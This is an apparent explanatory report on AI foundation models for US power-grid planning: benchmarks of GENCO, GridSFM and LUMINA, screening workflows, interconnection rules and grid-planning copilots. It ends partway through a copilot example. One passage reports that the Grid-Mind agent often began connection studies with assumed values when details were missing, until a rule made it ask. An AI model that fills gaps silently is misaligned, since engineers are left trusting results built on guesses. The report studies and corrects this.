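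Copying the solver's answers is not enough, because a set of plausible voltages can still break the laws of physics. Training therefore includes a penalty, which *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) describes as part of the project's standard software. GENCO refines its estimate in N steps. After each step it puts the estimated voltages into the power flow equations, calculates the mismatch at every bus, and passes the result to the next step. Training minimises

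loss = (distance from the solver's answer) + Σᵢ λᴺ⁻ⁱ × (average mismatch after step i)

with λ below 1, so that later steps count for more. The penalty makes violations smaller, but it cannot rule them out.

The last step is to adapt the trained network to a particular grid. Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on 900,000 cases from 100 small grids, cut from 10 public ones, and tested it on the 118-bus grid. Without any adaptation, its average error in active power was 11.07 MW per bus, compared with 2.30 MW for the DC approximation. Further training on 1,000 solved cases from the new grid reduced the error to 1.93 MW, and 10,000 cases reduced it to 0.27 MW. A network trained from scratch on the same data had errors of 3.81 MW and 0.92 MW. With 250,000 cases, however, training from scratch gave the better result.

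### GridFM and its partners

GridFM began as a research community before the Genesis Mission. Its founder, Hendrik Hamann, spent 26 years at IBM Research and now holds a joint appointment at Brookhaven National Laboratory and Stony Brook University. Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* puts GridFM's membership at more than 200 organisations and 500 people. The Linux Foundation's energy arm manages the software, and Brookhaven's *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* lists IBM Research, Hydro-Québec, Brookhaven, Stony Brook and Argonne among the main contributors. The first version, GridFM-v0, handled only power flow, according to the review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026). DOE was already supporting the work through another office, and helped fund GENCO.

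The new funding came on 1 September 2026, a date inferred from Bennet's (2026) *Brookhaven National Laboratory to Head DOE Initiative for Grid-Focused AI Model*. It is a Phase II award under the same call as the July projects (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*). Brookhaven keeps $3.9 million. The other $10.3 million is for 26 listed collaborators, an average of just under $400,000 each over three years, though some may contribute without being paid.

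The research partners are the National Laboratory of the Rockies, MIT, Cornell, Stony Brook, the University of Illinois and the University of Texas at Arlington. IBM Research, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, GE Vernova and Accenture provide computing and engineering, and the consultancy Alvarez and Marsal is also a partner. Nine partners come from the electricity sector or its public agencies. They include New York's grid operator, Con Edison, National Grid, the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), Alabama Power and the national association of rural electric cooperatives. The remaining four are the Linux Foundation's energy arm, the Advanced Energy Center, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the GridFM Corporation.

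Six of the nine electricity partners operate in New York. If they supply most of the real operating data, the model will learn far more about New York's grid than about the grids in Texas or the Midwest.

The project is mainly meant to simulate the effects of adding new loads, such as data centres, so that planners can compare many more options. Newsday reports that officials also see uses in daily operation, when utilities such as LIPA decide how to combine wind, solar and conventional plants. The project's quantitative goal is to simulate 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours.

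### What a billion scenarios a day would mean

A grid with 10,000 branches (lines and transformers) has about 50 million possible pairs of simultaneous outages. At a billion scenarios a day, a planner could test every pair in 72 minutes, or test them all under 20 different patterns of demand and generation in a full day. Testing the roughly 167 billion possible triple outages would take more than five months, which is too long for routine use.

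DOE's best-known claim about GridFM is Darío Gil's statement, reported by Power Magazine, that the model speeds up power flow calculations by a factor of 100. He gave the example of 10 billion calculations on a Texas grid, which he expected to take two months instead of 20 years. The team had not run that study. Finishing in two months would require about 1,900 calculations a second, compared with 16 a second for the conventional method. The new goal is six times faster than the two-month rate and would finish the study in about 10 days.

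The conventional rate in this comparison looks low. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) reports times for an exact solver from N-SIDE that reuses most of its work from one outage to the next. The solver took 6.76 milliseconds per outage, or about 148 outages a second, on a European test grid with 9,241 buses. That is nine times Gil's conventional rate, on a grid more than four times the size of his example. About 80 copies running in parallel would reach a billion outages a day.

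Using many GPUs at once could also reach the target. In *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier GridFM network on a British grid with 2,224 buses, and it took 5.9 milliseconds per scenario on one Nvidia H100. At that rate, about 70 H100s could run a billion scenarios a day. DOE is installing roughly 10,000 newer GPUs in a single system at Argonne.

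Speed alone is therefore an easy target for a three-year project. Brookhaven's announcement doesn't specify the grid size or permitted error, which would determine how hard the goal is. A billion answers in 2029 would be a modest achievement if they were approximate and covered a 2,000-bus grid, but a large one if they were accurate enough to approve a data centre on a grid with tens of thousands of buses.

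### Accuracy on test grids

Researchers long tested their neural networks on their own data, so nobody could compare the results. Rivera and colleagues built PFΔ to fix this. It is a public collection of 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids with 14 to 2,000 buses. It includes single and double outages, and cases at the loading limit, where the Newton-Raphson method has trouble converging.

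Puech and colleagues used it to compare GENCO with three earlier networks. The table shows the average mismatch per bus for GENCO, CANOS-PF (the best of the earlier networks on the 118-bus grid) and Newton-Raphson. All the neural networks were trained only on the 118-bus grid. The mismatch is in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines active and reactive power. An average bus on the 118-bus grid handles about 95 MVA.

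| Test | GENCO | CANOS-PF | Newton-Raphson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses, everything in service | 0.27 | 4.0 | below 0.001 |
| 118 buses, one element out | 0.45 | 5.6 | below 0.001 |
| 118 buses, two elements out | 0.58 | 6.3 | below 0.001 |
| 118 buses, at the loading limit | 22 | 72 | below 0.001 |
| 57 buses, new to the network | 49 | 170 | below 0.001 |
| 500 buses, new to the network | 870 | 2,300 | about 0.001 |

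On the familiar grid, GENCO's average error is well below 1% of the power at a typical bus, much lower than its predecessors', but its answers on a new grid are useless. Even on the familiar grid, every model's worst errors were often several times the power at an average bus.

GENCO loses much of its accuracy advantage over the DC approximation on larger grids. On grids with 2,000 and 10,000 buses, both have an average error of about 1 MW per bus. GENCO takes twice as long, but it also estimates voltages and reactive power, which the DC approximation leaves out. Planners need these estimates to check for low voltage near a new data centre.

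The test closest to real use was on Quebec's grid, the only real grid with published results. Hydro-Québec supplied measurements from its transmission network at half-hour intervals for all of 2024, and the researchers reduced the network to about 1,200 buses. GENCO trained first on artificial cases for this network and then on 15,000 real ones. Adding the artificial cases reduced its average error in active power from 21.1 MW to 3.36 MW, but the DC approximation, a much older and simpler method, was still slightly more accurate at 2.90 MW.

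GridSFM, from Microsoft Research and two universities, is a model for optimal power flow. Bhan and colleagues trained it on 54 grids with 500 to 4,000 buses, and its estimates of generation cost were off by 2.45% on average under new conditions on those grids. They adapted it to a French grid with 6,470 buses and an artificial one with 10,000, using 100 solved cases for each and less than 80 minutes on one GPU. If other groups can repeat this, small utilities could adapt a model without a supercomputer.

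### Unfamiliar grids

*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, November 2026) is the most thorough independent test so far. It tested GENCO, GridSFM and a third model, LUMINA, outside their training conditions. Without adaptation, GENCO was always worse than the DC approximation on complete grids that were not in its training data. LUMINA's plant outputs were five times as accurate as the DC method's on a grid from its training, but 17 times worse on a new grid that resembled its training grids in size and four other properties. GridSFM remained accurate on moderately unusual grids, but its errors on the most unusual one were ten times those of the DC method.

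A utility will normally adapt a model to its own grid first, so these failures matter less than they might seem. The results for small changes to a familiar grid are more worrying. Jolotia and Pareek removed lines from some grids and added lines to others. An adapted GENCO stayed more accurate than the DC approximation throughout, but its error increased as much as 5.5-fold after removals and 20-fold after an addition. The error on the changed grid stopped falling beyond 10,000 training cases.

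They also offer an explanation based on the DC approximation, in which a matrix B represents the whole grid. Each new line adds a positive term to the original grid's matrix B₀: B₊ = B₀ + b a aᵀ, where b is the strength of the line and a marks the two buses it joins. Each outage subtracts such a term. The programs that generate training data only remove lines, so every training case, and any average of training cases, lies at or below B₀. A grid with an added line lies above B₀, where the neural network has no examples and has to extrapolate.

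The Brookhaven project is meant for expansion planning, which consists largely of adding to the grid. The remedy looks simple, because a program that can delete lines at random can also add them, and the solver can compute the correct answers as before. It is unclear whether that would restore the accuracy, but it would be a sensible early test for the project.

### Errors near the limits

A grid has two kinds of limit, and the evidence differs between them. GENCO does well on the first, the rating of each line. Although only about 1 in 14,000 of the branches in its data for the 2,000-bus Texas grid was overloaded, its loading estimates for lines carrying between 100% and 110% of their rating were off by only 0.4 percentage points on average. It also handled larger disturbances than it had trained on. With ten elements out of service, it put 84% of buses within 1% of the correct balance,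 compared with 69% for the DC approximation.

The second limit is the most load that the whole grid can carry, the point where Newton-Raphson fails. The networks do badly near this limit, where voltages fall faster and faster as load increases. The adapted GENCO model in Jolotia and Pareek's test had trained mostly on the flatter part of the voltage curve, and it kept predicting a gentle decline. By the limit, its voltage error had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

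On the 118-bus grid, that limit is roughly 2.5 to 3.4 times normal load, a level few planners would consider. On the 2,000-bus grid, the cheapest-dispatch problem stops having a solution at only 1.31 times normal load, and a growing cluster of data centres could bring a region close to that level. LUMINA, which was trained on loads up to 1.01 times normal, did 16 times worse there than the DC method. GridSFM, which was trained on loads up to 1.20 times normal, stayed ahead of the DC method. The difference suggests that training on heavier loads helps a good deal. But GridSFM also kept producing answers beyond the limit, where no correct answer exists, and gave no warning that it was doing so.

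Under all conditions, a model can also look accurate on voltages but be badly wrong on power. Some neighbouring buses are so strongly connected that an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in the voltage angle between them shifts the estimated flow by 100 MW. If the angles at both buses were off by the same amount, the error would do almost no harm.

Kim and colleagues trained four neural networks from scratch on the British grid and compared them with a trivial rule that always predicts each bus's average voltage. Only the GridFM network had a smaller power mismatch than the rule, at 9.3 MVA per bus against 12.1, and the other three did worse. Two of those three, GridSFM and LUMINA, had been built for optimal power flow and adapted for this test, which may have hurt their results. A single Newton-Raphson correction, applied after removing each network's systematic bias, cut the GridFM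 network's mismatch to about 0.1 MVA.

### Fair comparisons of speed

Puech and colleagues found GENCO 28 to 29 times faster than Newton-Raphson on grids with 2,000 or more buses. On a 500-bus grid it was only twice as fast, and they recommend the exact solver for grids of that size. They let the solver use an 84-core processor of the same generation as the GPU that ran GENCO, whereas earlier studies had often compared a neural network on a whole GPU with a solver on one processor core. GENCO's speedup on the larger grids is less than a third of the hundredfold gain in Gil's example and far below the thousandfold gain that Hamann has reported for some analyses. At 28 times the speed, Gil's 20-year study would take about eight and a half months.

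When a neural network is compared with an exact solver, the choice of solver matters as much as the hardware. The same network can look much faster or no faster, depending on which solver a researcher picks. In October 2026, researchers at RTE, the French grid operator, timed seven open-source solvers on identical problems. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (Donnot, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest processed several hundred times as many cases per second as the slowest. The best of the three neural networks they timed beat the fastest solver on one core, but lost to it when the solver used the whole processor.

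GENCO's speed-up is measured against one solver package, PowerModels. Nobody has published a test comparing GENCO with the fastest exact solvers, and the speed-up could be considerably smaller against those. Donnot and colleagues did not time GENCO, and they don't dispute its results.

Exact solvers are also moving to GPUs. The RTE team built one that was about as fast as the best conventional solver on the largest grids. Outages are harder for GPUs because each one changes the structure of the equations. Hunkemöller and colleagues handle this by inverting the Jacobian of the intact grid once and treating every outage as a small correction to it. Their GPU program is competitive with an 80-core processor.

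Neural networks also compete with simpler methods. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) presents a linear method that needs no training. On a GPU, it was roughly 10,000 times faster than a single Newton-Raphson correction of similar accuracy.

For plain power flow, foundation models compete with exact solvers that are already nearly fast enough and linear methods that are even faster. They look more promising for optimal power flow, where GENCO was up to 81 times faster than an exact solver and its costs were within 0.3% of the best possible on a standard benchmark. They may also be useful for state estimation. GENCO always gives an estimate, even when measurements are too sparse for the classical method to converge, though it is less accurate than that method on larger grids. The Brookhaven project is more likely to give planners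 something they can't already get if it concentrates on problems like these.

### Screening first, then exact checks

Supporters of these models propose checking their results. Puech and colleagues suggest a "safeguarded hybrid workflow" in which the network evaluates every scenario and an exact solver recalculates those that look dangerous or have large mismatches. Grid operators have long used linear methods to screen outages in much the same way.

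The time saved depends on how many cases the network flags for an exact check. If an exact solver needs 6.76 milliseconds for each of the 50 million pairs of outages in the earlier example, checking them all would take almost four days. A network running at Brookhaven's target speed would screen them in 72 minutes. If it flagged 1% of them, the exact checks would add 56 minutes, for a total of about two hours. If it flagged 10%, the study would take more than ten hours, nearly all of it in the exact solver. In that case, a more accurate network that flagged fewer harmless cases would save more time than a faster one.

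False alarms only waste time. It is more serious when the network marks a dangerous case as safe, because nobody will look at that case again. A computer can catch some of these cases by putting the network's answer into the power flow equations and checking for mismatches, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But when Jolotia and Pareek lengthened some of the lines in a grid, LUMINA's choice of plant outputs became steadily worse while its mismatch stayed at 136 MW. Any threshold would therefore have sent either every case or none to the exact solver. Similarly, after a line was added, GridSFM's cost estimate was still within 1.1%, but its settings would have pushed nearby generators far beyond the reactive power they can supply.

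A screening model can be trained so that it provably never passes an unsafe case. In *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) use a type of network whose output is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of its inputs. This shape lets a computer prove whether the network ever passes an unsafe case by solving an optimisation problem. They adjust the network during training until the proof succeeds, which guarantees a false negative rate of zero. This guarantee is much stronger than a good average benchmark score, but it depends on an accurate description of the grid, and a network adjusted this way will tend to flag more harmless cases.

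The network's answer can also be used as the first guess for an exact solver, which then either finds a proper solution or visibly fails. On the Texas grid, a solver needed about 7.5 times fewer steps when it started from GridSFM's answer. This approach loses most of the network's speed advantage, because the exact solver still runs on every case, and it doesn't always work. Jolotia and Pareek cite a published test on a 10,000-bus grid in which a solver that started from GridSFM's answer never converged.

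Planners can also check a random sample of the cases that the network calls safe. If all 3,000 cases in a sample are safe, the true share of misses is probably below 0.1%. Among 50 million pairs, that could still leave up to 50,000 missed dangers. A sample of this size can expose a poor network, but planners would need millions of exact calculations to show that a network misses almost nothing.

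## Interconnection studies and the delays AI can shorten

An interconnection study for a new power plant or data centre includes many power flow calculations of the kind that foundation models approximate. It also involves correcting applications, designing equipment and working out who pays, and faster calculation does little to shorten those steps.

### One request from application to connection

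A developer who wants to connect a 200 MW solar farm applies to the grid operator and pays a deposit. The application includes evidence of land rights, a diagram of the plant's equipment and computer models of how that equipment behaves.

Staff then check the data. The diagram and the model may give different ratings for the same transformer, or the model may not run in the grid operator's software. The developer has to correct these errors before the study starts, and each round of corrections can take days or weeks.

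The grid operator groups the solar farm with other requests from the same application window and studies them together as a cluster. Under the older method, engineers studied requests one at a time in the order they arrived, so a project that dropped out could change the results for all the projects behind it.

For the power flow study, engineers add the whole cluster to a model of the grid as they expect it to look when the projects connect. They then run contingency analysis and list every line or transformer that would exceed its limit.

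A short-circuit study checks whether circuit breakers can interrupt the current during a fault. When a line touches the ground, for example, the current jumps to many times its normal level. New generators add to this fault current. If a breaker can interrupt 40,000 amperes and a new gas plant would raise the fault current from 38,000 to 41,000, the utility has to replace the breaker, even if every line has spare capacity. A solar farm adds much less because its electronics limit the current.

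Engineers also run a stability study, which simulates the seconds after a fault. They check that generators stay in step, voltage recovers and the new plant keeps running through the disturbance.

If the studies find a problem, the utility that owns the equipment designs a solution, estimates its cost and sets a schedule. To do this, the utility may have to visit a substation to see whether it has room for another breaker. The grid operator divides the cost among the projects that make the work necessary. Some developers withdraw when they learn their share, and the grid operator may then have to repeat the study without them.

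The remaining developers sign agreements that set out costs, dates and responsibilities. The utility then orders equipment, obtains permits and starts building. Large transformers and high-voltage breakers can take several years to arrive, and crews can work on an existing line only when the rest of the grid can run without it. After final tests, the utility energises the connection.

### How one overload leads to an upgrade

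Consider a line with a limit of 100 MW that carries 90 MW in the hardest case the planners test. A data centre asks to connect with a demand of 50 MW, and 30% of its supply would flow over this line:

new flow = 90 + 0.30 × 50 = 105 MW

The line would be 5 MW over its limit, so it needs an upgrade. The 30% share depends on the grid's layout and on which power plants supply the data centre.

The developer could also avoid the upgrade. It could reduce the load to 33 MW, because 30% of that is just under the line's 10 MW of spare capacity. It could choose another site, where perhaps only 15% of the supply would use this line and the full 50 MW would bring the line's flow to 97.5 MW. Or it could keep the current site and agree to cut demand by 17 MW in the few hours when the line is full.

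Now suppose the cluster includes a second load of 20 MW, which gets 25% of its supply over the same line. This adds 5 MW, bringing the total flow on the line to 110 MW. If the upgrade costs $20 million and the two projects split the cost in proportion to the flow they add, the data centre owes $15 million and the smaller project owes $5 million.

If the data centre withdraws, the line carries only 95 MW and nobody needs the upgrade. If the smaller project withdraws instead, the line is still overloaded and the data centre's bill rises to $20 million, which may lead its developer to withdraw too. One withdrawal can therefore lead to others. A real cluster can have dozens of projects that affect many of the same lines, so engineers have to rerun the study after withdrawals to find out which upgrades are still necessary.

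### Queues, waiting times and completion rates

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) of proposed power plants and storage in US interconnection queues at the end of 2024. This was down from about 2,600 GW a year earlier but still well above the capacity of all existing US power plants.

Most of these projects will never operate. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%. A typical plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from application to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. These times include construction as well as studies. The queue count is two years old, so it doesn't show the full effect of recent reforms.

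The laboratory's figures also leave out large consumers, whose requests are harder to count because a developer may approach several utilities about one data centre. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had more than 200 GW of large-load requests by late 2025, over twice its record demand, though much of that will probably never be built.

Demand forecasts are smaller than the queues but still large. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW. The utility AES Ohio expects new loads to nearly triple its peak demand by 2032. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had reported a year earlier. When forecasts change this quickly, a study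 can be out of date before the utility builds anything.

### Federal rules for generators

FERC regulates interstate transmission, including how generators connect to it. Its main rule for connecting generators above 20 MW is Order No. 2023, issued in July 2023. The order replaced studies of individual projects with studies of clusters. Transmission providers have 150 days to complete each cluster study and face penalties if they are late. Developers must show that they control at least 90% of their site when they apply. They also pay larger deposits than before and may owe a charge if they withdraw late and harm other projects.

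FERC lets regional grid operators depart from this standard process if they can justify the change. PJM puts generators and requests for long-term transmission service in a single queue and studies them in three phases. According to FERC, PJM's new cluster rules apply to requests dating back to October 2021, while older unfinished requests go through a separate transition process.

Grid operators have also created shortcuts for selected plants. In June 2026, FERC accepted a PJM fast track limited to plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. The fast track can accept up to 10 requests a year, according to a July filing by PJM (2026). The same filing lists ways for a new plant to take over the connection rights of a closing plant or use spare capacity at an existing plant's connection. These shortcuts save time by changing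 which projects go first or by reusing equipment, and none depends on faster software.

### Federal rules for large loads

Data centres have traditionally connected to the grid under state rules, as retail customers of their local utilities. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. FERC invited comments on whether studies could be faster, perhaps done within 60 days, for customers that agree to cut their power use, and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

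On 18 June 2026, FERC chose a narrower approach and sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Loads that share a connection with a power plant come under separate provisions.

Wilson and Li (2026) report in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that, for most of the grid operators, FERC suggested studies that take 60 to 90 days, applications at any time of year, and financial commitments that grow as a project advances. Large customers would also guarantee a minimum payment towards upgrades, so that other customers don't bear the cost if a data centre never opens. The law firm White & Case adds that grid operators would have to consider alternatives to conventional upgrades and explain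 any decision not to use them.

These are not yet binding rules. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, the orders did not change any grid operator's tariff, the rulebook that FERC approves. Each operator had to defend its existing tariff or propose changes. The National Law Review describes an option to delay the proceedings by up to 90 days, which gave operators until 16 November to prepare their own proposals.

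All six grid operators filed proposals with FERC between 13 and 19 November, according to an investment newsletter article, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). That article and *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) both report that PJM wants to study large loads and generators together in a single one-year review. Gayed says this would be about twice as fast as PJM's current process. Comments on filings made at the extended deadline are due by 15 December, according to the research group RMI, so the terms could still change.

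On 9 October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM proposal to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the proposal intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory.

MISO, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, proposed a 120-day study in October. It would be open to loads above 200 MW with new generation in the same zone, usually a single state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). Clean energy groups and some states objected that the plan did too little to protect ratepayers and favoured utilities that own both power plants and power lines over independent power producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*).

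The main study times compare as follows:

| Process | Who it is for | Study time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's standard cluster study | Generators above 20 MW | 150 days, before any restudy | In force since 2023, with regional variations |
| FERC's suggested large-load study | Loads of at least 50 MW | 60–90 days | Guidance from June 2026 |
| MISO's fast track | Loads above 200 MW with new generation nearby | 120 days | Proposed in October 2026 |
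| PJM's combined study | Large loads and generators | One year | Proposed in November 2026 |

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose territory runs from North Dakota to northern Texas, is ahead of the others. FERC accepted its large-load study process in January 2026. Under a related process, a new generator can get a quick separate study if it serves only a particular large load and connects within two substations of it. Since June, SPP has also been able to offer large loads as-available power for up to seven years while they wait for new plants or upgrades.

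FERC's June orders don't cover most of the Southeast or much of the West, where utilities run the grid themselves. They don't cover ERCOT either, because most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority. Texas passed its own law in 2025 for loads of 75 MW or more. A company that builds study software for one region therefore can't assume the same deadlines, data requirements and cost rules apply in another.

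### Genesis projects that could help with connections

Judging by their titles, none of the nine July grid projects is specifically about interconnection, but three could help new plants or data centres connect. Brookhaven's foundation model could also help.

The most relevant project is Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's effort to speed up electromagnetic transient analysis, which simulates very brief disturbances in detail. A conventional stability program might advance in steps of 4 milliseconds, about a quarter of one cycle of the grid's current. A transient simulation might use steps of 50 microseconds to capture the fast reactions of the electronics in solar farms, batteries and data centres. Simulating ten seconds of grid behaviour then takes 200,000 steps instead of 2,500, and each step involves more detailed equations.

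SPP's deposits indicate roughly how much work this involves. SPP requires a $100,000 deposit for its main large-load study and another $200,000 if the project needs a transient study. It can require these studies for large loads, and they are likely to become more common as data centres grow.

In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW switched to backup power after a fault on a transmission line, leaving the grid with far more generation than it needed. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reports that NERC, the body that sets US grid reliability standards, and PJM each sent FERC proposals on computing loads in November. PJM's proposal would require large computing sites to stay connected through certain voltage and frequency disturbances, according to Gayed. Engineers need simulations to check whether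 a planned site can do that, so a faster transient model could be useful even if the rest of the connection process stays the same.

A University of Utah tool intended to shift data centres' computing work to suit the grid could also help them connect sooner. Under PJM's November proposal, as Gayed describes it, large loads could choose faster or more flexible service if they can cut their demand within five minutes. A customer that failed to do so would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. In the overload example, software that could reliably move 17 MW of computing work elsewhere would let the data centre open without waiting for the line upgrade.

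The Electric Power Research Institute's AI agents are for local distribution networks, where rooftop solar panels, small batteries and vehicle chargers connect, usually under state rules. The agents might help utilities study these connections, but they would do little for a 500 MW data centre that connects to the transmission grid.

The most natural use of Brookhaven's model is early screening, when a developer wants to know which of 50 sites is least likely to need an upgrade. Connection studies often call for a new transmission line, and existing grid foundation models handle this kind of change badly. A utility would therefore still want an exact solver for the study it uses to set a developer's bill.

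### What automation has already achieved

Automated studies had saved a lot of time before the Genesis Mission began. In the best-known example, MISO tested software from Pearl Street Technologies, now part of the energy data company Enverus. According to the vendor, the software took 10 days to reproduce a first-phase cluster study that had originally taken nearly two years. That is about 70 times faster, within the range of 20 to 100 times that DOE set for grid decisions.

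The comparison probably overstates how much time MISO would save on a new study, because engineers had already corrected the data and settled many of the assumptions before the software repeated the work. The original two years probably included a lot of waiting and review as well as computing. A fairer test would time both methods on a new cluster, from the day the application window closes to the day developers receive results they can rely on.

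The software is built around an exact solver that can find solutions in difficult cases where ordinary solvers fail. It also automates much of the work engineers do by hand, such as setting up cases and looking for upgrades. It doesn't use a neural network to approximate the power flow, so for the Genesis projects, the MISO result is better evidence for automating engineers' routine work than for surrogate models.

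SPP and the technology company Hitachi announced a similar partnership in 2025. They aimed to cut study times by 80%, which would shorten a 10-month study to two months, but the software was still under development.

In April 2025, PJM began working with Google and Tapestry, a grid software project at Google's parent company, to use AI to check applications and bring PJM's planning data together in one model. Their announcement did not include processing times with and without AI. Checking applications is a promising place to start, because a mistake at that stage can delay every later step and a person can easily verify a correction.

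### How much time faster studies would save

In an invented example, a connection study takes 24 months. Computers run calculations for 4 of those months, and engineers, developers and utilities spend the other 20 on data, designs, reviews and negotiations.

If the calculations run s times faster, the time saved is

4 × (1 − 1/s) months

Running the computing 100 times faster cuts it to just over a day and saves 3.96 months, but the study still takes about 20 months. Running it 20 times faster saves 3.8 months, so moving from the bottom to the top of DOE's target range saves about five more days.

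Supporters of faster studies can reply that the other 20 months aren't fixed, because quick results could prevent some of the restudies. If developers could test a site in minutes, fewer would apply for places that need an expensive upgrade, and fewer would then withdraw. A shorter study also leaves less time for a developer's financing or plans to change.

Grid operators could also prepare for withdrawals. A cluster of 10 projects has 1,024 possible combinations of projects that stay and projects that leave. A fast model could analyze all of them in advance, so engineers would already know which overloads remain when a developer pulls out. With 50 projects there are about a million billion combinations, so operators would have to run the model on only the most likely ones.

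To illustrate the possible benefit, the table assumes that the 24 months include a six-month restudy, one month of which is computing. Only the computing speed changes in the first two rows, while the chance of a restudy also falls in the other two.

| Change | Time saved | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing 20 times faster | 3.8 months | 20.2 months |
| Computing 100 times faster | 4.0 months | 20.0 months |
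| 100 times faster, and half as many restudies | 6.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 100 times faster, and no restudies | 9.0 months | 15.0 months |

Eliminating restudies would more than double the total saving, but faster software is unlikely to achieve this, because developers also withdraw when they lose financing, a buyer for their power or a local permit. PJM said in 2025 that more than 40 GW of projects had completed its studies but were still not built, and it blamed causes such as financing, supply chains and permits. Faster studies would not have solved those projects' main problem.

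Easier screening could also attract more applications. If a public tool shows that a line has 10 MW to spare, several developers may apply to use it, and most of them will not get it. Fees can discourage this. According to Gayed, MISO proposed a non-refundable $250,000 application fee for large loads and would hold customers responsible for upgrades even if they never build.

Better siting is still the stronger argument for AI, because it can avoid construction as well as study time. In the overload example, a developer who finds the site with the 15% share does not need the line upgrade. That could save years, compared with the four months saved by faster computing. The benefit will be largest where the grid has spare capacity that developers can't easily find, and it will shrink as they use that capacity up.

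Computing speed will also matter more if FERC holds grid operators to shorter deadlines. Four weeks of calculations are a small part of a two-year process but nearly half of a 60-day study. Engineers would have little time to repeat a calculation that failed or contained a mistake. If the new large-load rules take effect, they could do more than the Genesis awards to make utilities adopt these tools.

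### The upgrades that still have to be built

DOE is paying for physical upgrades through a separate programme called Speed to Power. On 24 September 2026 it announced plans to help fund 31 projects in 26 states. Their total cost is put at $5.25 billion, with $1.9 billion from DOE and $3.35 billion from the recipients (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States*, 2026).

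The federal share alone is at least 90 times what DOE is likely to spend on the nine small Genesis grid projects and the Brookhaven model combined. Study software costs so little by comparison that it could be worth the money even if it only helped utilities avoid a few unnecessary upgrades.

The recipients expect to rebuild more than 1,500 miles of transmission lines or fit them with new wires. Replacing the wires, known as reconductoring, lets a line carry more power along the same route, often on the same towers. That avoids many of the land disputes that delay new lines. If the whole budget went to this work, it would cost up to $3.5 million a mile.

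The actual figure per mile is lower because the projects will also install grid-enhancing technologies on nearly 21,000 miles of line. These are devices and software that let existing equipment carry more power. Some use weather data to calculate how much power a line can safely carry at a given moment, since wind and cold air help cool it. Others steer power away from congested lines. In the overload example, the line would need only 5% more capacity during its worst hours to serve the new data centre. Utilities can often install such devices much faster than they can rebuild a line.

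DOE expects the 31 projects to make more than 23 GW of additional capacity available, at an average cost of about $230 million per gigawatt. For comparison, PJM alone expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because extra capacity on a power line is useful only if a power plant has electricity to send over it, and new plants would add to the cost.

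## AI copilots that run grid planning software

Much of the work in a planning study is operating software. An engineer prepares a grid model for each scenario, chooses which outages to test, starts the runs, extracts the results and writes them up. The RFA asks for AI copilots, which are language-model assistants that do this work on request. They run the power flow programs that planners already use, so they don't need a neural network that approximates the grid.

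Judging by the titles, only SAGE-DS, the "agentic grid engine" led by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), clearly takes this approach among the nine grid projects on DOE's July list. "Agentic" software chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal.

EPRI had already built a similar assistant for transmission planners. EPRI's *Building a Prototype Agentic Artificial Intelligence Platform for Transmission Planning* (2025) describes how the assistant works out a study's aims with the engineer, sets up and runs the simulations, and drafts the report. According to *PowerChain* (2025), a shortage of staff and money limits how many advanced studies utilities can do on the local networks that SAGE-DS is meant for. The evidence on how well copilots work comes from other research, some of it at DOE laboratories.

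### From a request to a draft report

Suppose a developer wants to connect a 150 MW data centre at a substation. An engineer asks the copilot in plain English whether any line would exceed its limit at the summer peak of 2030.

A copilot first has to check that it has enough information, because a language model may guess missing details. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested an agent for connection studies on 15 requests that lacked the location, the size or the type of connection. The agent handled only two correctly, and it often started the study with assumed values. After Shamseldein added a fixed rule that makes the agent ask for any missing detail, it handled all 15 correctly.

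The model then turns the request into software calls. The copilot's designers give it a list of functions and the inputs each one needs. The model writes a short command that names a function and fills in the inputs. An ordinary program runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next command. For the data centre, the commands might be:

1. Open the grid model for the 2030 summer peak.
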